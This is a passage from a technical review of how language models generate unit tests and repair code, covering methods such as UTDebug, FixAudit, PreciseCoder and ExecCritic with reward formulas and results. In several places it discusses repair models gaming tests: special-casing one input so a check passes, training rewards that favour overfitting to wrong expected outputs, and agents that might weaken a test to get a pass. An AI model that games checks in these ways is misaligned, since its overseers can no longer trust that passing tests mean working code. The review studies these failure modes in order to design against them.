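For $p = 0.6$, the right answer gets a majority 59.4% of the time and the wrong answer 17.4%. The remaining 23.2% are four-four ties. After dropping the ties, 77% of the remaining tests are right (59.4/76.8). For $p = 0.4$, the two majority figures swap and only 23% of the remaining tests are right, so voting makes a poor predictor worse.

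UTDebug's actual rule is slightly looser because it accepts an answer with four votes. In the worst case, one of the two answers always has at least four votes, so UTDebug discards nothing. Its accuracy in that case is 71% at $p = 0.6$ if ties are broken at random.

Voting works much better if no two wrong answers ever agree, because a wrong answer then never gets four votes and every test that survives is right. Even at $p = 0.4$, about 41% of the tests would survive. Real models are presumably between these two extremes. Voting removes slips in long calculations, which tend to give a different result each time, but a model that has misread the task may give the same wrong answer eight times.

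### Keeping an edit only if it passes more tests

UTDebug runs the program on its three tests and returns the program if it passes them all. Otherwise, UTDebug gives the repair model one of the failing tests, and the model edits the program. UTDebug keeps the edit only if the new version passes more of the three tests than the old one did. It repeats this for up to three rounds.

This backtracking guards against overfitting, where the repair model makes one test pass but breaks something else. An edit that gets 123 right but now gets 120 wrong passes no more tests than before, so UTDebug rejects it. But backtracking doesn't catch every overfitted repair. If the repair model added a line that returns 131 whenever the input is 123, the program would pass one more test and still pass all the others it passed before, so UTDebug would accept it.

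Backtracking can also go wrong if the vote has accepted a wrong output. Suppose the three tests are "123 gives 141", "120 gives 121" and "130 gives 131", and the faulty function passes two of them. A perfect repair returns 131 for the input 123, so it also passes only two, and UTDebug discards it. An edit that returns 141 for that one input passes all three.

A repair model that misunderstands the task can write a test that reflects the same misunderstanding. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of model errors in program repair, describes generated tests that fail on the faulty program and pass on the model's own patch, but fail on the developer's fix. Neither a vote nor backtracking would detect the error, because the patch passes the test.

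### What UTDebug achieved

The table shows the share of programs that Qwen2.5 32B had repaired after three rounds, as judged by hidden tests. Without tests, the model had to decide whether the program was faulty, explain any bug and fix it.

| Feedback | HE+Fix (%) | MBPP+Fix (%) | MBPP+Fix (Hard) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 79.1 | 39.1 | 32.9 |
| Any valid test | 84.8 | 49.5 | 22.9 |
| Failing test, untrained model | 85.4 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
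| Failing test, UTGen | 88.6 | 54.2 | 45.3 |

On the hard set, UTGen's tests led to 77 repairs out of 170, compared with 69 for the untrained model's failing tests and 56 for no test. Tests written without looking at the program led to only 39 repairs, fewer than with no test.

Stopping early is probably the main reason. On these programs, 25% of the 32B model's ordinary tests trigger the bug. If the three tests were independent, all three would miss it 42% of the time, and UTDebug would then usually return the faulty program unchanged. With UTGen's tests, all three would miss it about 8% of the time. Both figures are probably too low, because tests for the same program aren't independent. Without tests, the model could also wrongly decide that a program was correct, but it had no passing tests to stop it from attempting a repair.

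Prasad and colleagues also removed the two safeguards one at a time, using the 7B model on the ordinary MBPP+Fix set:

| UTDebug version | Any valid test (%) | UTGen's tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Without the vote | 30.8 | 26.2 |
| Without backtracking | 32.6 | 34.4 |

The vote matters far more than backtracking. Removing it lowered the share of programs repaired with UTGen's tests by 11.4 points and made those tests less useful than ordinary ones, since an input chosen to break a program tends to have an output that is hard to predict. The same model repaired 23.1% of these programs with no tests, so without the vote UTGen's tests would have added only three points.

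A round that writes three new tests needs at least three calls to the model for the inputs, 24 for the outputs and one for the repair. The comparison with repair without tests doesn't account for this extra computation.

### Stronger models gain less from their own tests

The models in UTDebug were weak at finding bugs unaided, which left plenty of room for a test to help. Bansal and colleagues also studied whether tests help with repair, using 11 recent models and the contest programs on which they had measured test writing. They told each model that the program had a bug, then had it repair the program with no test, after writing its own test, or with a generated test in the prompt. They used no voting or backtracking.

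| Model | No test, pass@1 (%) | Own test, pass@1 (%) | Supplied test, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1 | 66.8 | 82.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2 | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| Average of 11 models | 58.6 | 51.8 | 55.9 |

On average, the tests hurt repair, partly because only 55% of the models' own tests were complete failing tests, and a test that missed the bug lowered the chance of a repair.

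They don't explain all of it. When both tests were complete failing tests, the models repaired 63.9% of the programs with no test, 64.2% with their own test and 57.8% with the supplied one. Their own correct tests made almost no difference, and the supplied correct tests lowered the repair rate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a test is more useful when it fits the model's own line of reasoning. The models may also have needed no help with these programs. Without a test, they repaired only 47.6% of all the programs, compared with 63.9% of these, so a model that can write a failing test for a bug has often already understood the bug. SCALF's repair model, too, must have fixed some programs without a complete failing test.

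The value of a generated test also depends on how many programs are faulty to begin with. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write programs, test them with their own tests and revise them. This worked poorly on the easy problems in HumanEval and MBPP but showed more promise on the harder ones in LiveCodeBench.

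A small calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose one test in ten has a wrong expected output, and a correct test exposes half of the faulty programs. If 90% of the programs are correct, then 9% of all programs are correct but fail a bad test, while only 4.5% are faulty and fail a correct test. The repair model then works mostly on programs that need no repair. If only 40% of the programs are correct, the first group falls to 4% and the second rises to 27%, so a failed test is usually worth acting on.

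When the tests were known to be correct, two rounds of feedback raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MBPP+ from 77.0% to 86.0%, so the repair step was not the weak point. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out expected outputs. They showed the model the values of the variables while the program ran and let it judge whether they made sense. This improved results on both easy and hard problems, presumably because there was no wrong expected output to mislead the model. The method still relies on the model recognizing the mistake.

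### Training the repair model to use the tests

UTGen trains the test generator, and UTDebug adds safeguards around a repair model without training it. FixAudit, the method in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, trains a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, in four stages to both generate tests and repair programs.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of prediction. The model learns to predict what a given program will output for an input, which should help it identify why a program fails. It also learns to work out the correct output from the problem statement alone, which it needs to write tests. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the examples, and the researchers kept the roughly 32,000 with correct answers.

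The second stage trains the repair model by reinforcement learning. It receives the problem, a faulty program $P$ and a public test that $P$ fails, and writes a new program $P'$. The reward is

$$R_{\text{repair 1}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P' \text{ passes that test and every test that } P \text{ passed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tests in the second condition include hidden ones. This resembles UTDebug's backtracking, but it applies during training and uses tests known to be correct, so the model learns not to change working code.

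Many of the repaired programs still have bugs that the public tests miss. The third stage trains the test generator to find them. It reads the problem and the repaired program $P'$, and writes an input and an expected output. As before, $c$ is 1 if the output is correct, and $b(P)$ is 1 if program $P$ fails the test. The test generator also gets credit for breaking $k$ other attempted repairs of the same program, $P_1$ to $P_k$:

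$$R_{\text{test}} = c\left[\,0.5\,b(P') + 0.5\sum_{j=1}^{k} b(P_j)\right]$$

The extra credit makes the reward less sparse, but the sum isn't divided by $k$, so the other programs can easily outweigh $P'$. A test that breaks only $P'$ earns 0.5, while one that misses $P'$ but breaks three of the others earns 1.5. The formula therefore favors tests for common mistakes over tests aimed at $P'$, which is a little at odds with the method's main idea of targeting the particular program. Dividing the sum by $k$ would be an easy change to try.

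In the fourth stage the repair model trains again, now on the tests from the third stage. Let $\Delta$ be the number of hidden tests that the new program $P''$ passes and $P'$ failed, and let $a$ be 1 if $P''$ passes all the hidden tests. The reward is

$$R_{\text{repair 2}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P'' \text{ fails any test that } P' \text{ passed} \\ \min(1,\ 0.1\,\Delta) + a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

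The generated test doesn't appear in this formula. The repair model sees it but earns nothing for passing it.

FixAudit also uses a shared model that reads the program before writing tests for it, a combination the Code-A1 experiments didn't include. But as in CURE, generated tests don't affect the reward for writing programs, so FixAudit's success doesn't show whether a shared model would cheat if that reward depended on its own tests.

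### Why the test generator should read the code

The researchers explain the design with a problem about street lanterns. Lanterns stand at given positions on a street that runs from 0 to $l$, and the task is to find the smallest light radius that leaves no dark spot. A correct program has to account for the distance from the start of the street to the first lantern, half of each gap between neighboring lanterns, and the distance from the last lantern to the end. A program from CURE's coder included the gaps and the far end but left out the start of the street, and it still passed all the public tests.

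A test generator that reads this program can detect that it never compares the first lantern's position with the start of the street, and can then write a test with all the lanterns at the far end. For a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, the correct radius is 8, but the program returns 1. CURE's test generator receives only the problem statement, so it cannot tailor its tests to this bug. CURE selected the faulty program as its answer.

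The example is weaker than it looks, because random tests can easily trigger this bug. With two lanterns placed at random, the distance from the start of the street to the first lantern determines the answer about 42% of the time, and with ten lanterns about 23%. A few random streets would probably have exposed the mistake, if the test generator could work out the right radius.

Another of the paper's cases depends more on reading the problem statement carefully. The task is to find the integer closest to a number $X$ among those not in a list of excluded numbers, choosing the smaller one in a tie. According to the problem statement, the answer need not be positive.

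The original program searched outwards from $X$ but started at distance 1, so it never checked $X$ itself. A public test exposed this, and the repair model changed the starting distance to 0. The repaired program passed all the public tests and 13 of the 15 hidden ones, up from 10. It still contained the condition `c > 0`, which rules out zero as an answer.

The test generator then wrote a test with $X = 1$ and 1 as the only excluded number. Both 0 and 2 are equally close to $X$, so the correct answer is 0, but the program printed 2. Given this test, the repair model changed the condition to `c >= 0`, and the program passed all 15 hidden tests. In training, this repair would have earned 0.2 for the two new tests and 1 for passing every test.

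The repair fixed only the failure that the test exposed. The condition still rules out negative answers, so if $X$ is 1 and the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are excluded, the program prints 3, but the correct answer to the problem as quoted is −1. The contest may allow only positive numbers in the list. If so, zero is always available and the repair is complete. Otherwise, the hidden tests missed a bug that could have been found by rereading the same line.

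### FixAudit's results

The researchers compared FixAudit with CURE on four sets of contest problems, giving each method 20 calls to the model per problem. They retrained CURE using the same base model and training problems as FixAudit. CURE used its calls to write ten programs and ten tests. FixAudit used its calls for five cycles, each with an initial program, a repair, a generated test and a second repair. Of the programs that passed all the public tests, FixAudit then chose the one that passed the most generated tests.

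FixAudit's average pass@1 was 34.7%, compared with 23.1% for CURE. The untrained model scored 13.4% with a single program and 14.6% when it also tried to repair its programs using the public tests they failed. FixAudit reached 30.0% after one cycle of four calls, and the remaining 16 calls added 4.7 points.

Part of FixAudit's lead over CURE may come from the public tests, which FixAudit uses both to repair programs and to choose the final one. CURE chooses using only generated tests. In the experiments with TCS, adding the public tests raised the score by six points.

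| Version | Average pass@1 (%) | CodeContests (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete FixAudit | 34.7 | 30.9 | 33.0 |
| No generated tests when choosing the final program | 32.2 | 25.9 | 32.1 |
| No credit for breaking other repairs | 32.3 | 28.6 | 33.0 |
| Repair model must pass the generated test | 31.1 | 26.3 | 32.1 |
| Test generator doesn't see the program | 30.0 | 24.2 | 32.1 |
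| No fine-tuning on predicting outputs | 27.6 | 21.1 | 30.4 |
| Only the first repair stage, no test generator | 26.3 | 17.0 | 33.0 |

Hiding the program from the test generator lowered scores by 4.6 points on average. This is better evidence that reading the code helps than either example, and it agrees with Code-A1, where seeing the program raised scores by two points.

The benefit varies by benchmark, though. Adding the test generator and the second round of repair training nearly doubled the score of the first repair stage alone on CodeContests, but didn't improve it on LiveCodeBench. There, a repair model trained only on public tests did just as well when allowed the same number of attempts.

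The method also worked with a weaker base model, Llama 3 8B, which went from 4.6% with a single program to 11.2% with FixAudit.

### Why a test works better as a hint

Requiring the repair model to pass the generated test lowered FixAudit's average from 34.7% to 31.1%. The quality of the tests suggests why. The researchers checked the generated tests for two of the four sets, wherever they had a reference solution:

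| | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests checked | 1,039 | 541 |
| Correct output | 785 (75.6%) | 383 (70.8%) |
| Correct output, and the program fails | 134 | 173 |
| Correct output, and the program passes | 651 | 210 |
| Wrong output | 254 | 158 |

A failed test is a less reliable guide for repair than the 71% to 76% validity suggests, because the program passes most of the correct tests. On APPS, 134 tests expose a real bug and 254 have a wrong output. If the program fails all 254 of those, only about 35% of its failures are caused by a real bug. The same calculation gives about 52% on CodeContests.

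(Some of the programs were already correct, so no test could have exposed a bug in them. That makes the low count on APPS less of a criticism of the test generator, but a wrong test does the most damage to a correct program.)

A repair model that must pass every generated test therefore has to match a wrong expected output about half the time or more. When the expected output is wrong, a correct program fails the test and gets no reward, while a program that special-cases that input can pass. Training would then encourage the overfitting that the method is supposed to prevent.

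When the test is only a hint, a wrong test does much less harm. The reward depends on hidden tests, so the model does best by checking whether the test has found a real problem, fixing the program if it has, and leaving it alone otherwise. Over many problems, it can learn to give less weight to a test whose answer doesn't fit the problem statement. UTDebug's repair model can't learn this because it never trains on the outcome of its repairs, so the procedure has to filter out bad tests beforehand and treat the rest as correct.

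FixAudit needs hidden tests and reference solutions for almost 7,000 training problems. Once trained, the model can write tests and repair programs without either, but it can't be trained this way on tasks that lack trustworthy tests.

### Repairs that pass the tests but change too much

Even a correct test doesn't specify how the repair model should make the program pass. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a program models change when they fix it. A reviewer has to read every changed line, and a rewrite can introduce mistakes that the tests don't cover.

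They first trained Qwen3.5 4B with GRPO on programs with one-line bugs, rewarding it only for passing the tests. During training, its average edit grew from about four lines to eight. They also gave it 1,512 correct programs and asked it to fix them. It left 31% of these unchanged before training and only 19% afterwards. Every program in the training data had a bug, so the model had always needed to make an edit.

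PreciseCoder adds a second reward that compares the model's edit with a reference repair. Suppose a program has $m$ faults. For each fault $i$, the method takes the reference repair, replaces the part that fixes this fault with the model's own edit, and runs the tests. If the program passes, $f_i = 1$, and otherwise $f_i = 0$. It then looks for the smallest part of the model's edit that still fixes the fault, and calls the number of lines in it $e_i$. If the model changed $\ell$ lines in all, then

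$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i f_i \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_i f_i\, e_i$$

(The full formula also caps $e_i$ at a little more than the length of the reference fix.) Recall is the share of faults that the model fixed, and precision is the share of its changed lines that it needed. If the program passes all the tests, recall counts as 1. The total reward is

$$R = \tfrac{2}{3}\,T + \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_1 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

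where $T$ is 1 if the program passes the tests. A model that fixes a one-line bug by changing that line gets 1. If it rewrites ten lines when one would have done, its precision is 0.1, its $F_1$ is 0.18 and its reward is about 0.73.

Giving $F_1$ a weight of one third ensures that a passing program scores higher than a failing one, whatever their $F_1$ scores. Training uses GDPO with groups of $G$ attempts. After GDPO standardizes the two rewards, a passing and a failing program differ by at least 2 in the test reward, and any two programs differ by at most $\sqrt{2G}$ in $F_1$. So if the weight on $F_1$ is $\lambda$, a passing program always scores higher when $2(1-\lambda) > \lambda\sqrt{2G}$. For groups of six, $\lambda$ must be below 0.37.

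The table compares results on 1,205 faulty programs and 1,512 correct ones. EA-GRPO is an earlier method that penalizes long edits.

| Model | Training | Repaired (%) | Edit precision (%) | Lines changed | Correct programs left alone (%) | Correct programs broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | none | 36.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 | 30.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | tests only | 55.1 | 30.0 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
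| Qwen3.5 4B | EA-GRPO | 53.3 | 58.6 | 3.7 | 43.3 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | PreciseCoder | 55.3 | 64.9 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | none | 72.9 | 49.8 | 7.4 | 31.1 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | tests only | 76.3 | 43.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | EA-GRPO | 77.3 | 77.0 | 2.7 | 44.4 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | PreciseCoder | 79.3 | 79.2 | 2.6 | 45.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 86.1 | 61.5 | 4.1 | 48.0 | 9.3 |

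PreciseCoder cut the 4B model's edits from 13.8 lines to 3.0 without lowering the share of programs it repaired. For the 27B model, the simple length penalty did almost as well on faulty programs but broke noticeably more correct ones.

Zhan and colleagues attribute excessive editing to the test-only reward, and their results only partly support this. That reward lowered precision and made both models edit correct programs more. But before training, the 4B model already changed 15 lines to fix a one-line bug, slightly more than after test-only training. The models seem to have edited too much already, and the reward did not correct this and made some of it worse.

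The wording of the request matters at least as much for correct programs. When the prompt asked the model to check first whether there was a bug, the untrained 27B model left 75.5% of the correct programs unchanged, up from 31.1%. PreciseCoder reached 80.4% with the same prompt. Including some correct programs in test-only training also raised the 4B model's share to 73.7% with the original prompt, but it then repaired only 50.6% of the faulty programs.

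PreciseCoder may sometimes leave correct code unchanged because it runs out of reasoning tokens. The 9B version used up its reasoning budget of about 16,000 tokens on 99% of the correct programs, and it left the code unchanged in 52% of those cases. In the few cases where it stopped earlier, usually because it had settled on a supposed bug, it left the code unchanged only 14% of the time. With a larger budget, it might have mistakenly identified bugs in more of the correct programs.

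The tendency to make small edits carried over to larger programs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, the 9B version resolved 32.7% of the issues, compared with 28.1% after test-only training and 25.9% without training. Its successful patches were on average 29% longer than the developers' patches, compared with 58% longer for the model trained only on tests.

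A small trained model's reasoning can also make a stronger model's edits more precise. Zhan and colleagues gave the trained 9B model's written reasoning about each faulty program to GPT-5.6 Sol, which repairs far more programs on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol's edit precision rose from 61.5% to 66.1%, and the share of programs it repaired rose from 86.1% to 87.3%. Qwen3.8-Max's precision rose by 12.4 points, while the share of programs it repaired fell by 0.7 points. However, the reasoning has to come from a trained model. When the 27B model received reasoning from the untrained 9B model, its precision rose by 2.6 points, but the share of programs it repaired fell by 7.4 points.

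## Repairing whole repositories with tests the repair model cannot change

FixAudit and the other repair methods worked mainly on short programs with precise problem statements. In a real software project, repair usually starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request in ordinary language. The repair is a patch, a set of edits to the project's repository (its full collection of code and tests). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such issues from 12 projects. A patch solves an issue if it passes all of the issue's official tests, which are hidden from the models. Some of these tests fail before the fix, and the others already pass and must keep passing.

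A test for the palindrome function needed only an input and an output, but a test for a large project also has to import the right modules and follow the project's testing conventions. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Otter*, counted 6,863 files, including 810 test files, in Django, the web framework behind nearly half of these issues. The specification is looser too. The average issue is 182 words and may never state exactly what the corrected code should return. While the issue is open, there is no reference solution to run.

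People who report bugs rarely supply a test. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) cites a count showing that only 4% of the reports in a well-known collection of Java bugs came with one. Writing a test requires knowing roughly what causes the bug, which the person reporting it often doesn't know.

### Writing a test from an issue report

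Otter has GPT-4o write the test from the issue and the unrepaired code. The model first picks the relevant test files and the functions that probably need fixing. It then plans which code to read and which test to write or modify, and revises the plan up to five times. After it writes the test, ordinary code-analysis tools fill in missing imports.

No reference solution is available when these tests are written, so researchers score them later using the developers' eventual fix. The fail-to-pass rate is the share of issues for which the generated test fails on the unrepaired code and passes after that fix. Otter reached 31.4% on 449 issues, compared with 18.7% when GPT-4o was given only the issue and the project's name. A version of Otter that writes five tests from different prompts and picks one reached 37.0%, for about nine cents per issue.

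To pick a test, this version runs all five on the unrepaired code and discards any that pass, because the bug should make them fail. This check needs no reference solution, but it proves little by itself. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), examined 449 tests from an improved generator. On the unrepaired code, 406 of them failed, but only 167 of those (41%) passed after the developers' fix. Among the tests that failed because a result didn't match the expected one, about half passed after the fix, compared with 9% of those that crashed with an error.

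The improved generator therefore asks a model to read the issue and the test's output and judge whether the test failed for the right reason. If not, the generator rewrites the test, up to ten times. Without this judge, the fail-to-pass rate fell from 37.2% to 29.4%. The judge is unreliable, though, since it rejected 128 of the 449 tests the developers wrote.

The full system, e-Otter++, writes ten tests per issue and reached 63.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 267 issues from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it reached 42.7%. Those issues also came from less popular projects, so memorization may explain only part of the drop. Much of e-Otter++'s gain comes from running the tests on five model-written patches and preferring tests that at least one patch passes, which raised the rate from 47.4% to 63.0%. A test that no patch can pass is probably wrong. But this rule also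 favors a wrong test when a faulty patch passes it because both are based on the same misreading of the issue.

### The same mistake in the patch and the test

Most systems that repair repositories are agents, models that work in steps by running commands and reading the results. An agent often writes a patch and then its own test for the patch. Suppose it misreads "the next palindrome above" a number as "at or above". Its function returns 121 for the input 121, and its test expects 121, so the test passes and the agent stops with the wrong answer.

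In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern by having one GPT-5 mini agent write both the patch and the test for 433 issues. Both were wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. Tan and colleagues conclude that the patch and the test share a misreading of the issue. But some of the excess must come from difficulty, because a hard issue makes both errors more likely even without a shared misreading.

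Misreadings of the issue account for a good share of failures. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traces the defects in agents' patches to false statements in their reasoning. Of 182 such statements, about a third were about what the issue required, and most of the others were about how the existing code worked or how the fix would work. False beliefs about the requirements are the most likely to reappear in the agent's own test.

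Writing the patch and the test together can still be better than writing no test. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the agent solved 61.7% of the issues when it wrote both and 58.7% when it wrote only the patch. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), Cheng, Tufano and colleagues at Google found that an agent writing both produced tests for at least as many bugs as a dedicated test-writing agent, with no loss of plausible fixes.

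The tests that agents choose to write seem to have little effect on how many issues they solve. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found that these test files mostly print values for the agent to look at. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements per issue and only five automatic checks. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a new test file and solved 359 of the 500 issues. When the prompt told it to write one, it again solved 359, solving 27 issues it had failed before and failing 27 it had solved. When Kimi K2 Thinking was told not to write tests, it had to process half as much text and solved 13 fewer issues, a difference that could be due to chance.

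### How ExecCritic divides the work

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate agents, a test generator and a repair model. Both start as copies of Qwen3.5 35B and are trained separately. A control program passes results between them.

The test generator receives the issue and the unrepaired repository, and never sees a patch. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and a structured statement of the behavior the issue requires. The statement must give evidence for this reading of the issue and name other readings that the test generator rejected. The control program then runs the test on a clean copy of the unrepaired code. If the test passes or can't run properly, the test generator may try again, up to a total of five submissions. The control program freezes the first test that fails cleanly, so neither agent can change it.

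The repair model writes its first patch without any test. The control program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository, runs the frozen test, and submits the patch if it passes. If it fails, the repair model receives the test's output but not its code, and revises the patch, up to five times. The repair model can submit a failing patch if it judges the test to be wrong, so the test is partly advisory, as in FixAudit. After the fifth revision, the control program submits the latest patch even if it fails. If no test qualifies, it submits the first patch.

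Freezing the test stops the repair model from weakening it to get a pass. The two agents' errors still aren't independent, because both agents read the same issue and began as the same model. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can share a misreading. Separating the agents also prevents ExecCritic's test generator from targeting the mistakes in a particular patch. In Code-A1 and FixAudit, tests worked better when the test generator could read the program it was testing.

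In Django issue 14765, the frozen test caught a mistake in the repair model's first patch. The corrected code has to raise an error when an argument called `real_apps` has the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only `if real_apps:`. Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch skipped the check for an empty list, which also has the wrong type. The frozen test checks for an error in this case, so it failed. The repair model changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, the patch passed, and the control program submitted it. If the same agent had written both the patch and the test, its test could easily have missed the empty list too.

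In another case, a test helped the repair model find the right part of the code. Sphinx, a documentation tool, was splitting the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma. The model's first patch edited an unrelated parser. The test's output showed the garbled text, and after two revisions the model found and fixed the parser responsible. But it left the unrelated edit in place, which is the kind of unnecessary change that PreciseCoder trains against.

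### Rewarding tests that tell patches apart

A fail-to-pass test can still be too lenient to guide a repair. Tan and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a mathematics library that omitted brackets when printing certain fractions. One generated test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong string. It accepted the developers' fix, but also a patch that avoided the wrong string by simplifying the expression first, without fixing the bug.

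They then measured how much such tests matter by giving a repair agent tests from four generators and comparing its results with those it got on the same issues without a test. They split the fail-to-pass tests into two equal groups by how many plausible but wrong patches each test accepted.

| Generated test | Number of tests | Solved without the test (%) | Solved with the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
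| Fail-to-pass, strict | 552 | 67.3 | 75.8 |
| Fail-to-pass, lenient | 552 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Rejects the developers' fix | 474 | 44.5 | 40.9 |

All of the benefit came from the strict tests. Training on the fail-to-pass criterion alone would therefore reward many tests that don't help. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports this problem during reinforcement learning, when its test writer earned rewards for incomplete tests.

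ExecCritic's reward deals with this by also running each test on up to eight patches that models wrote earlier, which the official tests have already sorted into correct and wrong. Let $A$ be the test's accuracy on these patches, averaged over the two groups:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of correct patches that pass} + \text{share of wrong patches that fail}\right)$$

The test generator's reward is

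$$R_{\text{test}} = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{if it never makes a valid submission} \\ 0 & \text{if the test isn't fail-to-pass} \\ 0.2 & \text{if it is, and } A < 0.8 \\ 0.5 & \text{if it is, and } 0.8 \le A < 1 \\ 1 & \text{if it is, and } A = 1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose four of the eight patches are correct and four are wrong. A lenient test that accepts all eight has $A = 0.5$ and earns 0.2. A test that accepts the correct patches and rejects three of the wrong ones has $A = 0.875$ and earns 0.5. HarnessLLM, by contrast, gave its full reward for catching a single faulty program. The formula has one odd effect. If all the available patches are wrong, $A$ can't exceed 0.5, so even a perfect test earns only 0.2. (Positive rewards are also halved for attempts that take more than eight steps longer than the shortest one.)

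The repair model trains with one of the official tests as its frozen test, and its reward depends on the patch it finally submits:

$$R_{\text{repair}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch is invalid or changes a test} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it fails the frozen test} \\ 0.2 & \text{if it passes the frozen test but not all the official tests} \\ 1 & \text{if it passes everything after at least one revision} \\ 1.5 & \text{if it passes everything at the first attempt} \end{cases}$$

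The extra 0.5 encourages the repair model to solve the issue before any feedback arrives. When Tao and colleagues removed it, the share of issues solved by the first patch fell from 68.3% to 66.4%, and the final share fell from 72.6% to 71.4%.

Using an official test in training also avoids the problem that arose when FixAudit's repair model had to pass generated tests. If the frozen test were wrong, a correct patch that failed it would earn 0.1, while a wrong patch that passed it would earn 0.2. When Tao and colleagues trained repair on generated tests, the final solved rate was 70.9%, compared with 72.6% for training on official tests. The difference is small, which is mildly encouraging for projects that have few good tests. But even when training used generated tests, the top rewards required passing the official tests.

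### What training changed

Before training, the test generator's fail-to-pass rate on SWE-bench Verified was 22.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from DeepSeek V4 Flash raised it to 39.6%, and doubling the number of examples did not raise it further. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. Fine-tuning first seems to matter. Reinforcement learning on the untrained model made little progress, probably because so few of its tests received any reward.

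The choice of examples also mattered. After fine-tuning on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better test writer, reinforcement learning raised the rate only from 35.4% to 36.2%. Those examples left out the model's reasoning, while DeepSeek's included it. The missing reasoning may explain the small gain, but the two sets also came from different models.

The table shows how tests from each source affected repair. The solved rates are averages of three runs.

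| Source of the frozen test | Fail-to-pass rate (%) | Solved, untrained repair model (%) | Solved, trained repair model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained test generator | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained test generator | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Both repair models fixed fewer issues when given tests from the untrained generator. This can happen only when a test rejects a correct patch and the repair model replaces it with a wrong one. A lenient test can't lower the rate, because the model submits a first patch that passes, just as it would without a test. The untrained repair model had a net loss of about 20 of the 500 issues. It could have submitted its original patch even when the test rejected it, but evidently it often replaced correct patches instead.

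With both agents trained, the system solved 72.6% of the issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair model without tests. The trained repair model's first patches accounted for 7.1 points of that gain, and revising them with the generated tests added the other 4.3. A repair model trained without test feedback solved 68.7% with its first patch and 70.3% after revising with the same tests, so learning to use feedback added only about 2.3 of the 11.4 points.

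Better tests added surprisingly little. GPT-5.6 Sol's fail-to-pass rate was 26 points above the trained generator's, but its tests raised the solved rate by only about one point. Perhaps many of its additional good tests were for issues the repair model had already solved or couldn't solve. Official tests did better still, but they are part of the final scoring, so their row shows what near-perfect feedback could do.

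The setup with tests also uses more computation than the one without. The test generator can take up to 60 steps per issue, and in the 120 runs that needed revisions, the repair model took 13 more steps on average. Tao and colleagues say that the gain includes this extra work. They didn't test whether the repair model would do as well if it used the same computation to write several patches and choose among them. For short programs, Olausson and colleagues found that fresh attempts sometimes matched repair when both used the same amount of computation. Tao and colleagues also didn't test a version of ExecCritic in which one agent writes both the patch and the test, so the results show that good tests help, but not how much separating the two roles contributes.

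Other systems have also gained from separately written tests. *ReProAgent* (2026) reports that feedback from its tests raised the number of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified from 194 to 226. At Google, the test-writing agent built by Cheng and colleagues wrote plausible tests for 28% of 80 internal bugs, compared with 10% for an earlier method. With such tests, the company's repair system found plausible fixes for 30% more bugs. The system in *REAgent* (2026) solved more issues with generated tests even though, on average, only 23% to 46% of them were correct. The way a system uses doubtful tests must therefore matter, as well as how often its tests are correct.

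### Broader issues and other languages

ExecCritic helps much less on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues, than on SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, generated tests raised the solved rate from 81.5% to 85.7% on Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on Pro. Official tests would have raised it to 89.7% on Verified and 73.4% on Pro, so the generated tests delivered about half of the possible gain on Verified and 6% of it on Pro.

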